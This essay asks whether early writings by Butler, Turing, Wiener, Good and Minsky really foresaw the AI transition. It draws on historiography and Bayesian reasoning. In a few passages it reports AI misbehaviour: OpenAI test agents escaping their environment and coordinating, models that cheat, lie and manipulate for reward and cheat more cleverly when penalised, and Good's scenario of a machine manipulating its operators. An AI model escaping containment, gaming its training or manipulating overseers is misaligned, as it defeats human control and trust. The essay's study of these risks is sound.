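# Old warnings as evidence that a technological transition was foreseen: the case of AI

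## What it takes to say that a text foresaw a transition

In the mid-1960s the British mathematician I. J. Good wrote a paragraph about machines that would design better machines and so set off an "intelligence explosion". Carl Benedikt Frey of the Oxford Internet Institute retold it in the Taipei Times in 2026, calling it a "prophecy" that the world's most powerful institutions have since made their goal.

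People who live through a large technological change often go back to older books and articles and find writers who seem to have known about it. A *retrospective warning* is a text that later readers, who know the outcome, describe as an early warning of it. Here the outcome is a *transition*, a lasting change in how a society works that follows from a new technology. For the transition to advanced AI, the candidates range from an 1863 essay by Samuel Butler to the scenarios of the 2020s. Do these texts show that anyone saw the transition coming? Frey doubts that Good's prophecy will come true. He argues that invention is only as strong as its weakest link, so even if a machine sped up early medical research, clinical trials, factories and regulators would still limit progress. Evidently, a reader can call a text a prophecy before the outcome is known, even while expecting it to fail.

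Warning, forecast and foresight are easy to confuse. A *warning* tells readers that a harm may come, and usually that someone ought to act. A *forecast* is a claim about the future definite enough for others to judge right or wrong later. *Foresight* is a correct expectation held for reasons that bear on the outcome, rather than one that is right by luck. Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, traces the idea of superintelligence back to Good and to what he calls Alan Turing's "warning" of 1951. Turing had written that if a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than people do, "and then where should we be?" This is a warning but not a forecast, because a statement about what might happen if machines can think, with no date, is too indefinite to judge later. A warning can also be a good one even if the harm never happens, because people may have acted on it. If the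 harm would not have happened even without any action, the warning was a false alarm.

### Four meanings of "foreseen"

The claim that people foresaw AI can mean that someone described the possibility, that someone gave a mechanism or a date, that informed people at the time believed it, or that the public heard about it. Evidence that settles one of these may have no bearing on another.

A single dated text is enough to show that someone described the possibility, and there are many such texts about AI. In *Machina Ex Deux*, published in Playboy in 1961, the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke wrote that "the machine is going to take over", but admitted that the idea was hardly original. He called creations that destroy their makers "a tired old cliché" and traced the idea back through Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, Butler's *Erewhon*, *Frankenstein* and the Faust legend to Daedalus. If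 he was right, finding another old author who imagined machines in charge tells us very little about that author.

A mechanism or a date is harder to find. Crediting a text with foreseeing either one requires comparing the route it described with the route that events took. Good did give a mechanism. He reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at all such activities would also surpass them at designing machines. Clarke mostly avoided dates, and had reason to. According to *The Courage to Be Wrong About the Future*, an essay on his predictions, he had once put the first manned satellites in 1970 and the first Moon landing in 1978, both too late, and he later described his concern as "what, not when". A prediction without a date can't be proved wrong just because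 the event hasn't happened yet.

Texts rarely describe the correct mechanism in advance, as a ranking of fiction shows. In *Science Fiction Predictions of AI*, Yu (2026) listed the features of AI as companies built it and scored famous stories against the list. Ted Chiang's 2010 novella *The Lifecycle of Software Objects* came first, with 8.5 out of 10 for how people sell and use its artificial creatures and 4.7 for what the creatures can do. Even though Yu drew up the list after the fact, he found no work from before 2017 that clearly describes attention, the central mechanism of the transformer, which is the design behind today's language models.

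To show that informed people expected the transition, a historian needs letters, surveys, minutes of meetings or research budgets from many people. One published text is weak evidence of what a profession thought. The blogger jefftk (2026), in *Reading Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, quotes the end of Good's famous paragraph on the intelligence explosion, where Good finds it curious that people made this point "so seldom outside of science fiction". That remark is evidence that his colleagues did not commonly expect an intelligence explosion.

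Print runs, broadcasts and opinion polls can help show whether the public heard a prediction. Clarke had a large audience. He wrote for *Playboy*, and at the 1964 World's Fair in New York he told the BBC that the most intelligent inhabitants of the future world would be machines. TechRadar's *How Arthur C Clarke predicted the rise of AGI* (2026) revived the interview under a headline that credits him with a successful prediction. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is AI that can do any intellectual task a person can.) In the same interview, however, Clarke predicted intelligent servants bred from other animals, with great apes, dolphins and whales as candidates. A viewer in 1964 had no way of knowing which of the two predictions to believe.

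### Sentences that only later readers can write

In the 1960s, the American philosopher Arthur Danto explained how descriptions like "early warning" depend on what happens later. He imagined an Ideal Chronicler who knows everything that happens as it happens, including other people's thoughts, and writes it down immediately. In May 1618 the Chronicler can record that some men in Prague threw royal officials out of a window. He cannot record that the Thirty Years War has begun, because nobody yet knows that there will be a thirty-year war. Danto called "The Thirty Years War began in 1618" a *narrative sentence*. *What did Danto show?*, a recent paper on his argument, defines this as a description of an event that includes reference to later events. Similarly, the Chronicler can record Isaac Newton's birth, but not that the child is a famous scientist.

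"Good's paper was an early warning of the AI transition" is also a narrative sentence. In 1965 the Chronicler can write that Good published a paper, set out its argument and even record what Good was thinking as he wrote. He cannot add "early" or "of the AI transition", because whether those words are true depends on events decades after Good finished the paper. Van den Akker (2025), in *Knowledge and Narrative*, quotes the philosopher Louis Mink's remark that only in retrospective stories are "battles decisive, and ideas seminal". Van den Akker's own example is Telemachus in the *Odyssey*, who left the armoury door open and so let his enemies arm themselves, though he did not mean to. In the same way, an author may have "warned of" something he never thought of.

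*What did Danto show?* plays down the worry that this makes such sentences suspect. It gives two reasons why people who have every fact of the day can miss an event's significance. Sometimes the future is still undecided. When a population of animals splits, no biologist can say whether a new species has begun, because that depends on what the descendants do. At other times the facts are there but the concept is missing. In 1831 Charles Darwin and the geologist Adam Sedgwick spent hours looking for fossils in a Welsh valley and did not notice the scored rocks and moraines that a glacier had left all around them. The paper concludes that both things happen in biology and geology as well as in history, and that neither has much practical importance, because everybody knows that an undecided matter has to wait.

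A historian seems justified in using hindsight to call Good's paper an early warning. But that description depends on what happened later, so it is a mistake to read it as a report of what Good knew.

For AI, much of the later history has not happened yet. By November 2026 AI systems write software, help to build their own successors, and carry out long tasks using tools with little human direction (such systems are called AI agents). METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks at the AI company Anthropic studying how AI contributes to building new models. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) quotes the central estimate: since October 2025 the test scores of Anthropic's models have grown 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR attributes most of the acceleration to AI. Outsiders cannot check the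 figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses. AI agents have also carried out several well-publicised hacks. But human researchers still direct AI development, and no AI system yet designs its successor without them. No machine surpasses people at every intellectual activity, and none has taken power from them or caused deaths on a mass scale. Those outcomes are still predictions. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect an AI that could replace a company's human researchers in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. Less than three months earlier, however, even the most aggressive version of their own model gave a probability under 4% to a speed-up as large as the one they now infer. Naam, in *The Most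 Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, disputes such forecasts using records of real work inside OpenAI and Google, where AI handles much shorter tasks than the forecasts imply. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that many premises of the most alarmed forecasters remain hotly contested.

"Good gave an early warning that AI would speed up AI research" may already be a true narrative sentence. "Good gave an early warning of the intelligence explosion" is like saying "the Thirty Years War began this morning" in Prague in 1618, when nobody could have known how long the war would last. We can call something an early warning before the outcome is known if we fix the term's meaning beforehand. Anthropic, for example, has an early-warning threshold for risks from automated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section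 in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judges it plausible that the company's models of July 2026 had crossed it, while agreeing that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. People can argue about that verdict now because the rule was written first, but nobody wrote such a rule for Good's paper.

### The virus of the precursor

Danto's point concerns the later half of the sentence. The earlier half, which states what the author thought, is open to a different error, *precursorism*, in which historians read past authors as early holders of a later idea. Georges Canguilhem, a French philosopher who worked on the history of medicine and biology, called this the "virus of the precursor" and regarded a taste for finding and celebrating precursors as the plainest symptom of incompetence in the field. *Georges Canguilhem y la Epistemología Histórica* (Silveira, 2024) sets out his reasoning.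 A precursor would be someone who walked the first stretch of a road that another person finished later. Such a figure has to belong both to his own period and to the one he anticipated, and the historian can manage this only by lifting his ideas out of the setting that gave them their sense. People often call Aristarchus of Samos, the Greek astronomer who put the sun at the centre, a precursor of Copernicus. Canguilhem replied that one should make sure two journeys are on the same road before laying them end to end.

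In 1969 Quentin Skinner, a British historian of political thought, described a related habit that he called the "mythology of prolepsis", in which the reader confuses the significance a text has since acquired with what its author meant. Bouterse (2016), in *Nature and history*, recalls some of Skinner's examples. A careless historian turns the Levellers, radicals of the English Revolution who wanted to extend the vote, into advocates of modern liberal democracy. Another treats a fourteenth-century pamphleteer's attack on the papacy as a contribution to an eighteenth-century French constitutional debate, which the pamphleteer can scarcely have intended.

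Good's 1965 paper invites this confusion. Good was not asking anyone to stop developing AI, and readers in the 2020s who quote the paper's best-known paragraph as a warning may be surprised by its first sentence: "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine" (reprinted in Hackaday's *Musing On AI From 1964*, 2026).

Taken strictly, though, Skinner's rule forbids too much. He wanted historians to describe what people did only in terms those people had available. Bouterse objects that this would rule out every sociological and psychological explanation of the past, most of which the people being explained would not have understood. He proposes distinguishing two kinds of anachronism. A *causal* anachronism is a belief that something was the case when it could not have been, which is always an error. A *conceptual* anachronism applies a present concept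 to a time that lacked it. This is an error only where the thing described could not exist without the concept. A social role, for example, cannot exist in a society that has no idea of it.

The distinction between causal and conceptual anachronism is useful for reading old texts about machines. It is a causal anachronism to write that Butler worried about language models in 1863. Writing that Good described what researchers now call recursive self-improvement (an AI system that designs its own successor) is a conceptual anachronism, which does no harm if his text really describes the same structure.

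Canguilhem himself worked in this way, despite his severity. *Narrative and epistemology* (Chimisso, 2015) describes his history of the reflex, the involuntary movement that follows a stimulus. Historians had credited the idea to René Descartes, but Canguilhem disagreed. In Descartes' account, an object tugs on a nerve, which opens pores in the brain, and "animal spirits" then flow outward to the muscle. The tug inward and the flow outward are different kinds of process, so nothing is reflected. Thomas Willis, a seventeenth-century physician with a far more fanciful theory of life, described spirits running both ways along the nerve and turning back like light or an echo, so Canguilhem gave him a place in the history of the modern concept. Canguilhem could make that judgment only because he knew the modern concept. Even Silveira's exposition of the virus calls Canguilhem one of the main precursors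 of a philosophical movement.

The test that Canguilhem applied to Descartes and Willis gives a mixed result for Good. His text includes the step from better machines to better machine designers. But he also thought that builders would first have to understand more about the human brain or human thought, and the people who built today's language models did not wait for that.

### How often a match is luck

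Even if an old text's author meant roughly what later readers think he meant, and events matched, he may have been lucky rather than foresighted. The wording isn't enough to tell, since a lucky author and an insightful one may write the same sentence. It helps to know the *denominator*, which is all the comparable texts, including the forgotten and the wrong ones, from which someone picked this one.

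Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how the denominator enters. In odds form, with "luck" short for an essay without insight, it reads:

P(insight | match) / P(luck | match) = [P(insight) / P(luck)] × [P(match | insight) / P(match | luck)]

The bar means "given". The first bracket is the odds before anyone looks at the match. The second is the likelihood ratio, which measures how much more often insight produces a match than luck does.

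Suppose, using invented numbers, that 5 of 500 essays about the future of machines rest on real insight, and that each of these has a 0.2 probability of matching events. Each of the other 495 has a 0.01 probability of matching by luck. We would then expect about 1 insightful match (5 × 0.2) and about 5 lucky ones (495 × 0.01). In terms of odds, the prior odds of insight are 5 to 495, or 1 to 99, and a match multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, 0.2/0.01 = 20, to give 20 to 99. A match therefore raises the probability that an essay is insightful from 1% to 20/119, or about 17%, which leaves odds of about five to one that its author was lucky.

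If none of the 500 authors had any insight, the probability that at least one essay matches anyway would be 1 − 0.99^500, about 99%. With the five insightful authors included, it is 99.8%. Because the two probabilities are nearly equal, the existence of a matching essay is almost no evidence that anybody had foresight.

The table shows which kinds of match would raise the 17% if the prior odds stay at 1 to 99. These numbers are invented too.

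| What the author got right | Likelihood ratio | Probability of insight |
|---|---|---|
| One loose match | 20 | 17% |
| One detailed match (probability 0.1 with insight, 0.001 by luck) | 100 | 50% |
| Two independent loose matches | 400 | 80% |
| Two matches and eight misses | 73 | 42% |
| One undated claim, with sixty years to come true | at most 2.2 | at most 2% |

Detail makes a prediction less likely to match events, but it reduces a lucky guesser's chances much more than those of someone with foresight. A detailed match is therefore stronger evidence of foresight. A stated mechanism also strengthens the evidence if events followed it. If they didn't, the mechanism counts against the author, who reached a correct conclusion for reasons that had no bearing on it.

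The last row shows why dates matter so much. If a guess has a 1% chance of matching events in any one year, it has a 45% chance over sixty years. Even an insightful author who was certain to be right would be only about twice as likely to produce a match as someone guessing. Clarke's "what, not when" belongs in this row.

Several hits by one author are the best evidence in the table, provided that the hits are independent and the author's misses are counted too. Predictions that machines will think, beat people at chess and write verse may be a single prediction in different words. Counting eight misses lowers the 80% to 42%. An article that cites Clarke's thinking machines but treats his dolphins as a curiosity leaves out a miss. People also select passages within a text. The blogger jefftk had only ever seen people cite Good's paper for one paragraph.

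Real essays do not fully meet the example's assumptions, and the differences can either weaken or strengthen the sceptic's case. Authors copy one another. If the 500 essays were variations on 20 independent originals, the chance of at least one lucky match would drop from 99% to about 18%, and luck would be a much poorer explanation of a match. But whoever decides what counts as a match already knows the outcome, and hindsight bias, the tendency to judge an outcome more predictable once one knows it occurred, makes a loose fit look close. This raises the probability of a "lucky" match.

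A text can also help bring about the events it predicts. Noema's *The Politics Of Superintelligence* argues that people repeated the speculations of Good and the mathematician John von Neumann so often that they acquired "the weight of prophecy" and made the future they described look self-evident. Frey says that companies are now deliberately trying to build Good's machine. If they succeed, Good's prediction will have come true partly because engineers grew up on the idea, and that would be so even if his reasons had been bad.

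## The early essays read in full, 1863 to 1966

Most people know the early essays on thinking machines from a few quoted sentences. Muehlhauser (2012), in *AI Risk & Opportunity*, arranged such sentences in a timeline of ideas about AI as a possible catastrophe, from Samuel Butler in 1863 to 1993. One commenter objected that the timeline was "a cherry picked set" that left out the many qualified people who doubted the danger. In reply, Muehlhauser asked for criticism from before 1993. One example is the computer scientist Arthur Samuel's refutation of a famous warning, published in *Science* in 1960. People who quote the early essays also tend to leave out the author's jokes, hopes, dates and doubts, which in several cases change what the author seems to have been warning about.

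### Butler's kind masters

Butler was 27 and farming sheep in New Zealand when he wrote to The Press, a Christchurch newspaper, under the name Cellarius. *Darwin Among the Machines*, printed on 13 June 1863, applied the ideas in Charles Darwin's *On the Origin of Species*, then less than four years old, to machinery.

Butler argues by analogy with evolution. Machines have developed from the lever to the *Great Eastern*, a giant steamship of the day, far faster than any animal has changed, so he counts them as a new kingdom after the mineral, vegetable and animal. He says machines are selected for their usefulness to people, much as animals are shaped by natural selection, and that some keep useless parts that show their descent. Engineers keep adding "self-regulating, self-acting power", which he expects to be to machines what intellect has been to humans. He predicts that, after ages of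 this development, people will find themselves "the inferior race", having built their own successors.

Muehlhauser quotes those words and joins them with an ellipsis to Butler's later claim that machines will one day hold "the real supremacy over the world". He ends the quotation with the call for "war to the death" against every machine, and labels the letter a warning of an existential risk to humanity. But the ellipsis removes about half the letter, including a forecast that humans will survive. Butler expects machines to keep people much as people now keep horses and dogs. Under their rule the human race will go on improving, and people will probably live better tame than wild. Machines will treat people kindly because they depend on people to feed them, repair them and produce their young. Butler supports this by claiming that eating meat has made sheep and cattle happier. He also writes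 that people would like nothing better than "a fertile union between two steam engines".

Butler's ending is odd too. He demands that people destroy all machines at once and return to "the primeval condition of the race", and adds that anyone who objects that this is impossible proves that people are already slaves. No reader could act on such advice, and Butler closes by offering his subject free of charge to the local Philosophical Society.

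Not much in the letter can be checked. Butler noticed that machines often shrink as they improve, and computers have done so enormously. He thought watches might make clocks extinct, which has not happened. He saw that machinery already helped to make machinery, and AI systems that write code for their successors take this further. But people still build the factories and repair the machines, so machines still depend on people, which was his reason for hoping they would treat us kindly. He gave no date for the supremacy of machines beyond "in the course of ages". Even so, the letter can seem topical. The blog Rough Type reposted all of it, under the wrong year, with the comment that it "echoes loudly today".

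### What Turing said on the radio

Alan Turing's famous remarks about machines in charge come from two radio talks of 1951, which later writers often treat as one. The BBC broadcast *Can Digital Computers Think?* (Turing, 1951) on 15 May and repeated it on 3 July. In it he mainly defended the view that it is "not altogether unreasonable" to describe digital computers as brains. Near the end he asked where people would be if a machine thought more intelligently than they do.

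As Wilks quotes him, Turing says that humanity would feel greatly humbled and that "this new danger is certainly something which can give us anxiety". Turing calls the danger new by comparison with an older one, which Wilks leaves out without marking the gap. Turing had just said that pigs or rats might in theory overtake people too, and humble them in a similar way. He explained that nobody worried about this because pigs and rats had lived alongside people for so long without growing much cleverer. He considered the danger from machines closer. If it came at all, it would almost certainly come within the next thousand years, which made it "remote but not astronomically remote".

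Turing's full passage does give a date, but it is so distant that nobody alive today will see the prediction fail. He was more worried about machines than about being outwitted by pigs.

He gave the other talk, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory* (Turing, 1951), on *The '51 Society*, a BBC discussion programme made in Manchester in which a panel responded to a guest's talk. The panel's regulars included the mathematician Max Newman and the philosopher Michael Polanyi. Turing's heresy was to reject the common view that "you cannot make a machine to think for you". He proposed building a machine that learns from experience and teaching it like a child. It would make mistakes and would sometimes produce new and interesting statements.

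Turing then turned to the consequences, asking his audience to suppose, for the sake of argument, that the machines were a real possibility. He said intellectuals would oppose them for fear of losing their jobs, but would be wrong to worry because they would have plenty to do trying to understand what the machines were saying. Once machine thinking had started, it would soon "outstrip our feeble powers", since machines would not die and could talk to one another to sharpen their wits. People should therefore expect the machines to take control at some stage. Muehlhauser ends his extract at "take control", but Turing's sentence continues "in the way that is mentioned in Samuel Butler's 'Erewhon'". Butler reused his letter in *Erewhon*, a satirical novel of 1872 whose people have destroyed their machines after a scholar convinced them that the machines would supplant them.

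Turing was right about learning. Companies now train their systems on examples and feedback instead of writing out rules for thought. AI agents also exchange messages, as he expected. In his interview *Jerry Kaplan on Why AI Won't Kill Us All*, Yascha Mounk describes how agents being tested at OpenAI in 2026 coordinated with one another in real time after escaping the closed environment meant to hold them. The claims that machines will surpass people at everything and take control remain forecasts.

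### Whether the jokes were serious

Diane Proudfoot, a philosopher at the University of Canterbury in New Zealand, argued in *Mocking AI Panic* (2015) that Butler and Turing were making fun of people's fear of thinking machines. If she is right, timelines of AI risk present the two men's satire as serious prediction.

Her case is strong for Butler. In the preface to the second edition of *Erewhon*, he denied that he had meant to ridicule Darwin and described the chapters on machines as a deliberate example of "the specious misuse of analogy". He also argued the opposite view in a second article, "Lucubratio Ebria", which is printed directly after the letter in *Canterbury Pieces* (Butler, 1914). There he says that machines are extra limbs by which human beings extend their own bodies. Someone looking for an early vision of people merging with their tools could quote that article.

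Turing's case is harder to decide. His friend Robin Gandy, quoted in an editor's introduction to the 1950 paper *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, remembered Turing reading passages aloud "always with a smile, sometimes with a giggle". In the paper, Turing considers the objection that thinking machines would be too dreadful to contemplate. He thinks it too insubstantial to need refuting and suggests consolation instead, perhaps in the transmigration of souls. This certainly mocks the fear, but Gandy also recalled that Turing wrote the paper to persuade people that machines were capable of intelligent behaviour.

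Both of Gandy's recollections can be true, because they concern different claims. Turing was serious about the claim that machines could think. He mocked the habit of treating an unpleasant consequence of something as evidence that it is impossible. This leaves open what he thought about the consequence itself.

Without the jokes about intellectuals and *Erewhon*, Turing still argues that machines can learn, do not die, and can share what they learn, and so may overtake people. But he gives no reason why they would then take control, which is the step that would make his talk a warning. For that step he refers his listeners to *Erewhon*, a comic novel. Removing the joke from Butler's letter would also remove the argument, because both consist of the comparison between machines and animals. Machines did go on improving under selection by their users, as Butler described. It does not follow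 that they will rule, any more than it follows for wheat, which people have also improved and spent their lives tending.

George Eliot handled the same idea more openly. In "Shadows of the Coming Race", a chapter of her last book, *Impressions of Theophrastus Such* (1879), the narrator worries his friend Trost with a future in which machines repair and reproduce themselves and crowd out human beings. The machines would do everything people do, but without consciousness, so there would be nobody "even to enjoy the silence". When Trost demands to know whose premises these are, the narrator answers that "nobody really holds them". The chapter describes the possibility more sharply than Butler's letter does, but it is no evidence that Eliot expected any of this, because her narrator disowns it. I. J. Good considered a similar world in 1970, "a zombie world" of unconscious machines, in a passage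 that Muehlhauser reprints.

### Wiener's warning and Samuel's refutation

Norbert Wiener was an American mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines. In May 1960 *Science* published his article "Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation", a serious argument he had developed from a lecture to fellow scientists the previous winter. He wanted to correct the popular belief that nothing can come out of a machine that people have not put into it, and that people therefore always remain in control.

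His counterexample was a program Samuel had written at IBM that learned to play draughts. After some hours of practice, it could beat Samuel. Wiener then turned to speed. He granted that people might in principle understand everything such a machine did, but they might understand it too late, just as a driver may see a wall too late to stop.

The last part of Wiener's argument concerned the purposes people give machines. Suppose a machine learns to direct a war by playing war games, which its makers score by some rule for victory. If the rule differs from what the country really wants, the machine may win by that rule and destroy the country in the process. Wiener compared this to tales in which magic grants wishes too literally, such as "The Monkey's Paw", in which a couple wish for two hundred pounds and receive it as compensation for the death of their son. Researchers who work on giving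 AI systems the right goals now often quote his conclusion that people had better be sure that the purpose they put into a machine is the one they desire, and "not merely a colorful imitation of it".

Quoting only this part leaves out a condition. Wiener was writing about machines that act so fast and irrevocably that people cannot effectively interfere once they have started them. With that condition included, his argument allows two remedies, getting the purpose right or keeping the ability to step in.

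Samuel replied in *Science* that September, under the same title with "A Refutation" added. He wrote that a machine "is not a genie" and has no will. Apart from rare malfunctions, it puts out only what people have put in. In his view, any intentions it appears to have are either the programmer's own or subsidiary ones that it derives by the programmer's rules. He accepted that programs might one day rewrite those rules, and even that one machine might design a better one, but only after someone had told it how to proceed. He argued that there must always be a gap between carrying out human wishes, however indirectly, and having a will of its own.

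Good (1962) gave a third opinion in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*. He reported that people at computing conferences kept repeating that a computer does only what its programmers tell it to do "except when it goes wrong". He thought the cliché was becoming less convincing. One program had proved that the base angles of an isosceles triangle are equal by using the fact that the triangle AOB is congruent to its own mirror image, BOA. The proof was neater than anything its programmers would have thought of. In a note, Good suggested that people would say a machine had made a judgement when its designers did not fully understand the logic of its decision. He expected such decisions to result from reinforcement, which means training a machine by reward and penalty.

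Later systems mostly support Wiener's warning about purposes. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training language models on human feedback and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board, reviews the evidence in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (2026). He reports that current training produces models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise the cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly. A high score earned by cheating is a fair example of what Wiener called an imitation of a purpose. It arises much as in his war game, because the scoring rule differs from what the makers wanted.

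Samuel's maxim is harder to refute than it looks. Developers choose the scoring rule, the data and the procedure that adjusts the model, so in a sense everything comes from them. Mounk mentions a suggestion that models may pick up the idea of taking over from the science fiction in their training data. If so, people put that in too, and Samuel would be right, but that would not be reassuring. His mistake was to assume that people would understand everything they put in, when a trained model can learn to cheat without anyone telling it how.

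In the same reply, Samuel made an exception, now little remembered, for large networks of artificial neurons whose connections start out random and change with training. Because nobody would know the final connections, the behaviour of such networks would be unpredictable and potentially dangerous. If practical machines of this kind ever appeared, he wrote, people would have to examine their implications much more closely than he or Wiener had. Today's language models are machines of this kind, so the published refutation of the most serious early warning exempted the technology that engineers went on to use.

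None of this settles whether machines will threaten human control in general. Christiano thinks that if people built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the chance of a takeover would be about 50%. Jerry Kaplan, the AI entrepreneur whom Mounk interviewed, grants that AI may already have reached something like general intelligence, but thinks it is about as likely to threaten human existence as hostile aliens are to land tomorrow. Wiener described a way machines can go wrong, and machines now do go wrong in that way, but his article gives no means of estimating how bad the results could be.

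### Good's case for building the machine

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* grew out of talks Good gave in Los Angeles in October 1962 and at an engineers' meeting in January 1963. He finished a first draft in April 1963 and revised it in May 1964. The paper's famous paragraph on the intelligence explosion is in a four-page section about what an ultraintelligent machine would be worth, as Jeff Kaufman (the blogger jefftk) found when he read the whole thing in 2026. Of the 52 pages before the references, 34 deal with recall and how assemblies of neurons might store meaning. Good was mainly proposing a theory of the brain that he hoped would help engineers build the machine.

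His opening sentence, that human survival depends on building the machine early, makes sense in this setting. He explains why briefly in the section on value. The machines would cause social problems, but they might also solve them, along with those "created by microbes and men", and would give humanity a good chance of surviving indefinitely. To value the machine in pounds, he took an estimate that the economist John Maynard Keynes had been worth at least 100,000 million pounds to the world and multiplied it by a million, which he called one "megakeynes".

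But Good also wrote that "the sign is uncertain", meaning that the machine's value might be enormously negative, and that the human race might become redundant. The machine would be the last invention people need make only if it were "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Barrat, in *Why a superintelligent machine may be the last thing we ever invent*, complains that writers often cut this proviso. He is right that it matters, because it shows that Good did not know how to control the machine and hoped that the machine would explain. In 1965, Good presented the dangers as reservations in an argument for building the machine.

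Good came closer to a warning in texts that people quote less. *Speculations on Perceptrons and Other Automata* (Good, 1959), a lecture he gave at IBM in December 1958, already described an "explosion" of machines designing better machines. Good thought it might lead to Utopia or to "the extermination of the human race", and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving people. By 1970 he was arguing that an off switch might not be enough. In the passage that Muehlhauser reprints, the machine recommends its own operators, sees that they are well paid, later replaces them with robots, and has its opponents ridiculed and if necessary imprisoned. Good wanted an association to study the matter and hoped that people would have discussed the safeguards thoroughly by 1980. The 1970 text is a warning in the full sense because it describes a harm and asks for action, which makes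 it a better source than the 1965 paper for an early warning from Good.

He predicted the machine's design well. He expected vast artificial neural networks that would work in parallel, learn by reinforcement and handle ordinary language with ease, and that might "generate fine prose and poetry at high speed". His predictions about hardware were less accurate. He suggested linking the artificial neurons by tiny radio transmitters, which nobody does, and he said that large computers would "surely" reach a billion pulses per second by 1980. Processors of that speed went on sale around 2000.

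Good was closer to the truth in 1959 than in 1965 about whether designers would first have to understand the brain. In the 1959 lecture, he wrote that the natural belief that people cannot imitate intelligence without understanding it "is not logically watertight", since they might copy the brain's structure without understanding it. Today's networks copy that structure only loosely, and they work although nobody fully understands them.

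Both of Good's forecasts about when the machine would arrive were wrong. His 1959 passage on the explosion gives no date. In 1962 he offered, "for what it is worth", a guess of 1978. Three years later he thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. This replaced a single year with a probability and extended the horizon by more than twenty years. Vinge (1993) quoted the later forecast in *Technological Singularity*, when it had seven years left to run.

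The 1962 essay also contains a second scenario that few people mention. Good admitted that machine intelligence might have a ceiling, in which case people would have to make do with machines that combined "a modicum of intelligence" with an immense memory. He thought such machines would be extremely useful for finding information and would transform scientific research. They would also translate languages and write music and poetry at great speed, though most of it would seem uninspired by the standards of gifted people. The main hope for science would then lie in "specially bred men and women". The machines he described closely resemble the chatbots of 2023, but anyone who credits Good with foreseeing chatbots is relying on the scenario he presented as less likely.

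Nobody can yet judge whether Good was right about the intelligence explosion. His argument requires a machine that can design machines, and it requires each improvement to make the next one easier, or at least not much harder. On the second point he offers only guesses about cost. In 1962 he thought that once engineers could build a machine with the latent intelligence of a baby, they could build a baby Newton for a small percentage more. In 1965 he thought it "fairly probable" that ultraintelligence would cost twice as much as ordinary intelligence.

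That is close to the current dispute, which Noahpinion's *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?* summarises. Ramez Naam argues that AI research has diminishing returns, so each gain in ability produces a smaller gain in speed, and further progress needs exponentially more computing power and money. The economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas find that AI progress has accelerated but that each unit of it has cost more than the last, and they conclude that new ideas in the field are probably getting harder to find. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel answers that AI research resembles mathematics, where persistence and many easy gains took AI from failing at addition to solving famous problems within a few years. If Naam, Garicano and Imas are right about costs, the weak point in Good's argument is the step he passed over most quickly.

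### From "survival" to "extinction"

Barrat, a documentary filmmaker, reports that Good eventually reversed his opening sentence. In 1998 a society of computer engineers gave Good its Computer Pioneer Award and asked him for a biography. He wrote one in the third person, but nobody read it out at the ceremony. Good's former assistant, Leslie Pendleton, gave Barrat a copy after Good died in 2009. In it, Good recalls using the sentence during the Cold War and adds that he "now suspects that 'survival' should be replaced by 'extinction'". He thought that international competition would prevent people from stopping the machines from taking over, and that "we are lemmings".

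The report seems reliable. Barrat quotes the document at length and says who gave it to him. The change also fits Good's earlier writing, since he called the sign uncertain in 1965 and worried about the off switch in 1970. Barrat is less dependable on where the idea of an intelligence explosion came from. He traces it to talks that Good gave in 1962, after IBM asked him in 1960 to evaluate an early neural network, but Good had already described it in his 1958 IBM lecture. In a note to the 1962 essay, Good traces the idea of an "explosive" development in science to a 1951 journal contribution.

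Virginia Tech, where Good taught, lists *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* among its technical reports with a date of March 2005. The catalogue record describes a three-page reprint from the 1965 volume. The abstract still begins with the claim about survival, but this does not show what Good believed in 2005, so it is not evidence against the reversal.

The reversal is good evidence of what Good suspected in 1998, but it does not make his 1965 paper a warning. He kept the mechanism and changed his mind about whether the result would be good. One reason he gave, which is missing from the famous paragraph, was that competing nations would not be able to stop. In *The Singularity*, David Chalmers also separates the mechanism from its value. He treats Good's paragraph as the basic argument that machine intelligence would climb rapidly, a claim that an optimist and a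 pessimist can share.

### A warning that the editors supplied

In September 1966 *Scientific American* published an article on artificial intelligence by Marvin Minsky of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, a founder of the field. In September 2016 the magazine reprinted a few sentences of it in its regular column of old extracts. That month's column was titled "50, 100 & 150 Years Ago" in print and *A Veiled Warning on Artificial Intelligence from 1966* online.

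Minsky argues in the extract that a program could improve itself substantially if it had a rudimentary understanding of how it solves problems and could recognise an improvement. Programs of the day could improve only programs much simpler than themselves. Once people devise programs with a real capacity for self-improvement, he writes, "a rapid evolutionary process will begin". After an ellipsis, he writes that superior intellects on earth would completely change human activities and aspirations, whether or not people could keep some control of the machines, "assuming that we would want to".

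That last clause makes "warning" a doubtful description. Minsky names no harm, asks nobody to do anything, and leaves open whether people would even want control. He does predict a great change, but he gives no date to check, and in the sentences that the editors cut he says it is hard to know how close the threshold is. His condition for self-improvement was partly wrong, or at least stricter than necessary. AI systems now help to improve their successors by writing code and running experiments, although they have only a patchy understanding of how they work. It is unsettled whether this will lead to Minsky's rapid evolution, which is the same question that Good's explosion raises.

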